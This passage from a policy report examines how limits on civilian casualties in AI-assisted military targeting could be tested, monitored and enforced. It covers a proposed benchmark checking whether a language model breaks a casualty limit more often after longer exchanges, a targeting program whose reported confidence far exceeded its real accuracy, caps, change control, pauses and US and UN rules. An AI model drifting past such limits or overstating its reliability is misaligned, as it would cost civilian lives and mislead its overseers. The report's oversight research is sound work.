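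### The missing test of a casualty limit

No known published experiment gives a language model a numerical casualty limit and tracks whether its choices stay within it over many turns. The closest design uses absolute constraints without numbers, so it cannot test how a model handles such a limit. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets rules of engagement for a simulated checkpoint and uses a second model to check compliance. If the first model suspects that noncombatants are present, it may only observe and report. Operators cannot override the safety rules.

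A researcher could adapt Drinkall's benchmark to test whether a model breaks a casualty limit more often after a longer exchange. The prompt would set a cut-off of, say, ten expected deaths, give a casualty estimate for every strike, including those on military targets, and let the model ask for higher approval. Some runs would present a decision after two turns, and others would present the same decision after twelve, with the same facts about the target. To reliably detect a rise in violations from 5 to 15 percent, the researcher would need about 140 runs at each length. Drinkall ran 30 per model.

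Outside researchers could run these tests only on models they can access. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that armed forces are deploying AI systems for targeting without transparent testing, so the public cannot check whether the military versions keep to a limit.

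## Proposals for limits that are harder to loosen

A single order can raise a cut-off value, and an assumption about how many flats are empty can halve a casualty estimate. Critics of automated targeting have proposed several remedies, including caps on total harm and an automatic pause after a disaster. None of them prevents every way of loosening the limits, and most work only if someone counts the deaths afterwards.

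### Correcting estimates against counted deaths

Suppose planners expected a total of 100 civilian deaths from 50 strikes, and investigators later counted 180. The correction factor is 180 ÷ 100, or 1.8. Multiplying by this factor raises an estimate of 6 deaths for a new strike to 10.8, so under a cut-off of 10 the strike needs higher approval. The written limit is the same, but some strikes that the biased estimates put below it now exceed it.

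This comparison helps correct for estimates that planners lower by assumption. If they assume half the residents have left and the residents are still there, deaths exceed the estimates and the factor rises. The comparison also offsets the bias that arises because a cut-off tends to select underestimates.

Reviewers need to examine individual strikes before applying the factor. If one strike estimated at 2 deaths killed 82 people and the other 49 together killed as many as estimated, the factor would still be 1.8. Applying it to every strike would send many sound plans to a higher command and leave the disaster unexplained. The factor also cannot correct an estimate of zero, because zero times 1.8 is zero. Planners expected no civilian deaths at Hawija, and probably none at Minab. A force would have to track such strikes separately, for example by recording deaths per hundred strikes expected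 to harm nobody.

The two figures must also measure the same thing. The US casualty estimate includes the injured, so comparing it with deaths alone would hide part of the error. The result also depends on whose count the reviewers accept. If the military counts 150 deaths and outside monitors count 210, the factor is 1.5 or 2.1, and the estimate of 6 for the strike rises to 9 or 12.6.

Comparing estimated with actual casualties would mainly require investigators. Checking a random sample of strikes would reduce the number needed, and would include strikes that nobody reported. A sample of fifty would have covered about 5 percent of the strikes in the 2025 Yemen campaign. Even that would be a lot of work for the one specialist reportedly left at Central Command, so the comparison would need some of the staff that the Pentagon has considered restoring. The correction factor only requires knowing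 whether the estimates were right, so it doesn't depend on measuring how far the estimation tools reduce casualties, which the Pentagon considers impractical.

### Capping the total

Under a cumulative cap, staff keep a running total of the casualty estimates for all strikes in a period. Once the total reaches the cap, further strikes need approval from a more senior authority. Israel had such a cap for two days in October 2023.

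Suppose the cap is 60 expected deaths a week and staff propose 40 strikes with 3 expected deaths each. Every strike passes a per-strike cut-off of 5, but the total is 120 expected deaths. The commander can carry out the 20 most valuable strikes, have staff redesign the others to endanger fewer people, or ask for a higher cap. The cap is the most direct remedy for growth in the number of strikes, because a program that doubles the length of the target list doesn't double the harm the commander may cause without asking for a higher cap.

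A cap on total estimated civilian deaths still has gaps. People whom the software wrongly flags as fighters are not in the casualty estimates, so their deaths do not count towards the total. If actual deaths are 1.8 times the estimates, a cap of 60 allows 108 deaths. Officers may also treat the cap as a quota, as Michael Schmitt feared they might in Israel.

A cap may also stop lawful strikes. The legal test applies to each attack separately, so a strike can be proportionate even after the week's cap has been reached. David Deptula, who had criticised the cut-off of zero in Iraq and Syria, also doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with a power such as China (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Pentagon, however, described its 2022 plan as scalable to a large war.

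The best defense of a cap is that leaders can set it to suit the war they are fighting, and that strikes exceeding it are referred to a senior authority, not banned. But the cap becomes a formality if that authority approves every request, as General Austin reportedly did. To detect this, a force would need to record how many requests its senior officers refuse.

### Recording every change

Engineers who run critical software use change control: nobody alters a setting without a named approver, a stated reason and a record. A military force could do the same for cut-off values, the rank that may approve a strike, and the score at which software flags a person. If officers lowered that score to get more targets, as one officer said happened in Gaza, the record would show who did it, when, and with whose permission.

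The approver should see the share of fighters among the people the change adds, because the share for the whole list can be much higher. In the earlier example of one million adults, about half the people on the longest list were fighters, but only 7 percent of those added by the last change were.

The approver also needs a recent test of the program, because its confidence scores can be badly wrong. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program reported 90 percent confidence but was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

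*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying every AI system to an identified legal person who can revoke its authority. Other software would check the system's actions in real time against machine-readable legal instruments. In targeting, this design could keep a program from running at a threshold that nobody with authority had signed, but it would not establish whether the threshold was a good one.

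Looser settings could also expire unless somebody renews them. In Iraq and Syria, permission to exceed the usual casualty value in one city block sometimes lasted only hours.

Change control takes time, and some officers worry about delays longer than a few hours. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves. A rule that ties each change to a test result partly addresses this concern, since better results would justify a looser setting.

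Change control works better against quiet adjustments by staff than against decisions by leaders. It would not have stopped the Israeli order of 7 October 2023, which came from the high command, but it would have left a record of the reasons for the order and the date on which someone had to reconsider it.

### What Congress could ask

Outsiders cannot check any of these limits without records, and sometimes the military does not have them either. After air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. In the first days of the Iran war, leaders of the responsible House committee could not tell reporters how AI was being used, according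 to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Specific answers about testing, logging and human review would help most in detecting when a limit is loosening.

The most useful figure from testing is the error rate at the threshold in use, measured in conditions like those of the war. Investigators would also need a log of each strike that records whether a person or a program found the target, the planners' casualty estimate, the assumptions behind it, and every warning that somebody dismissed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, and a log would show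 whether they did.

Congress could ask how often human reviewers reject a target. If tests show that 100 of every 1,000 target files are wrong but reviewers reject only ten of the 1,000, at least 90 wrong files get through, whatever the rules require of reviewers. Supervisors could also add files with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

Contracts may restrict access to the data needed to monitor a system's performance. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether even the Pentagon can get this data for systems that belong to private companies. The Pentagon would have to secure access when it buys the systems.

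None of the tests or logs requires disclosing a limit while it is in force, and Congress can review the current numbers in secret and publish them after the campaign. Militaries usually argue that publishing limits helps an enemy, because fighters who know that the cut-off is ten can keep eleven civilians beside every command post. The argument has some force, since the US method counts people whom the enemy has forced to act as shields. But the eleventh civilian would send the strike to a higher command, which could still approve it, and fighters can guess at a limit from the strikes they see.

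### A pause after grave harm

In an essay for Foreign Policy in Focus in July 2026, Hudson proposed that Congress adopt a "civilian stop rule". After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine its data and how officers approved the strike, and the government would explain publicly what part the system played. Hudson compares the rule to an error budget in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they understand and fix the problem.

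The law already requires a force to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, but this duty ends with that attack. The proposed pause would extend to later missions that use the same system. It would restore a check after a strike and put pressure on commanders to finish investigations, since they would want the system back. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has recommended something similar, including new tests or suspension when doubts arise about a system's reliability or legality.

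The Minab strike shows that the effect of a pause depends on when it starts and who decides. The preliminary inquiry took up to eleven days to find American forces responsible. At the average pace reported for the war, US forces would have carried out roughly 4,000 to 7,000 strikes before a pause that waited for the inquiry. The military reportedly had evidence almost immediately, so letting the command responsible for the strike decide whether to pause would give it a reason not to look closely.

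Suspending the software alone might not have helped either, because staff planning by hand could have chosen the same school as a target using the same outdated database entry. In a case like Minab, a useful pause would cover targets that depend on old entries, whichever program displays them.

One objection to pauses is that they lead to deaths in fast fighting. According to a Pentagon declaration cited by Just Security, US forces used Maven, with help from the chatbot Grok, to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. Without the system, staff would find fewer missile launchers in time, and some of the launchers they missed would fire. An enemy might also fake evidence of a massacre to trigger a pause.

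A narrow rule would partly address this. It could exempt strikes that defend troops under fire or hit missiles about to launch, and suspend only the use in question, such as nominating fixed buildings. A short initial pause would limit what an enemy could gain from a fake. But Hudson does not define "grave" or "comparable", and how much the rule would restrict operations depends largely on those words. A pause after every strike that killed one civilian could stop a campaign, while a threshold of 100 deaths would have triggered a pause after the strike on Minab but not after the one on the port of Ras Isa.

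### The US defence bills

Congress has included some of these ideas in its versions of the annual defence bill for 2027. Just Security described the main provisions in July 2026.

| Provision | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senate, section 1647 | Commanders and operators who can supervise and stop a system, training in how to question its output, realistic tests, and a repository of failures |
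| Senate, section 1653 | A clear and accountable human chain of command for any use of force |
| House, section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| House, section 1524 | An update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that supports or influences decisions to use force |

Both bills cover decision-support software, which leaves approval to a person. The Senate's section 1647 applies to military AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons. The House text lists "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", a description that fits Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said planning normally involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible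 to follow.

The bills would be most effective against the removal of checks. They would require operators to learn how to override a system and testers to examine it before the military fielded it. But the repository proposed in the Senate would collect failures of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it might never include a strike in which the software correctly displayed a wrong database entry.

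As Just Security describes them, neither bill would set a cut-off value, a cumulative cap or a rule for correcting estimates. Just Security also finds that lawmakers have not addressed reviews after strikes to which AI contributed, or the pace of operations. American and Israeli forces hit 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, by Airwars' count. Some stricter ideas appear only in separate bills. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records relating to targeting decisions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would ban autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The Defense Secretary could waive that ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only for a system that makes no more errors than a human operator. The Senate's defence bill includes the ban without a waiver.

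By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January, and negotiators can drop provisions from either bill.

The Pentagon can also change the directive itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered an update by early September. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the new version would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations (DefenseScoop, 2026). A limit in a statute is harder to loosen because a Defense Secretary can't rewrite it, but it can still be weakened in practice. Hegseth cut most of the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence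 even though the law requires the center.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN arms talks in Geneva since 2014. A group of government experts there has worked on elements of a possible international instrument but has not settled whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

Rules on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the software used in Gaza and Iran. Just Security defines autonomous weapons as systems that detect and target without human intervention. The Israeli and US militaries say people make the decisions, which would put Lavender, the Gospel and Maven outside that definition.

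Governments could agree to require that a person have real control over each attack. If they defined control by the time and information that person has, an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds might not meet the standard. Governments that already use automated targeting software would have a strong reason to oppose that wording. Even if they accepted it, the rule would cover only how a person approves a strike, and governments would still need a separate provision to limit how many civilians the strike may kill.
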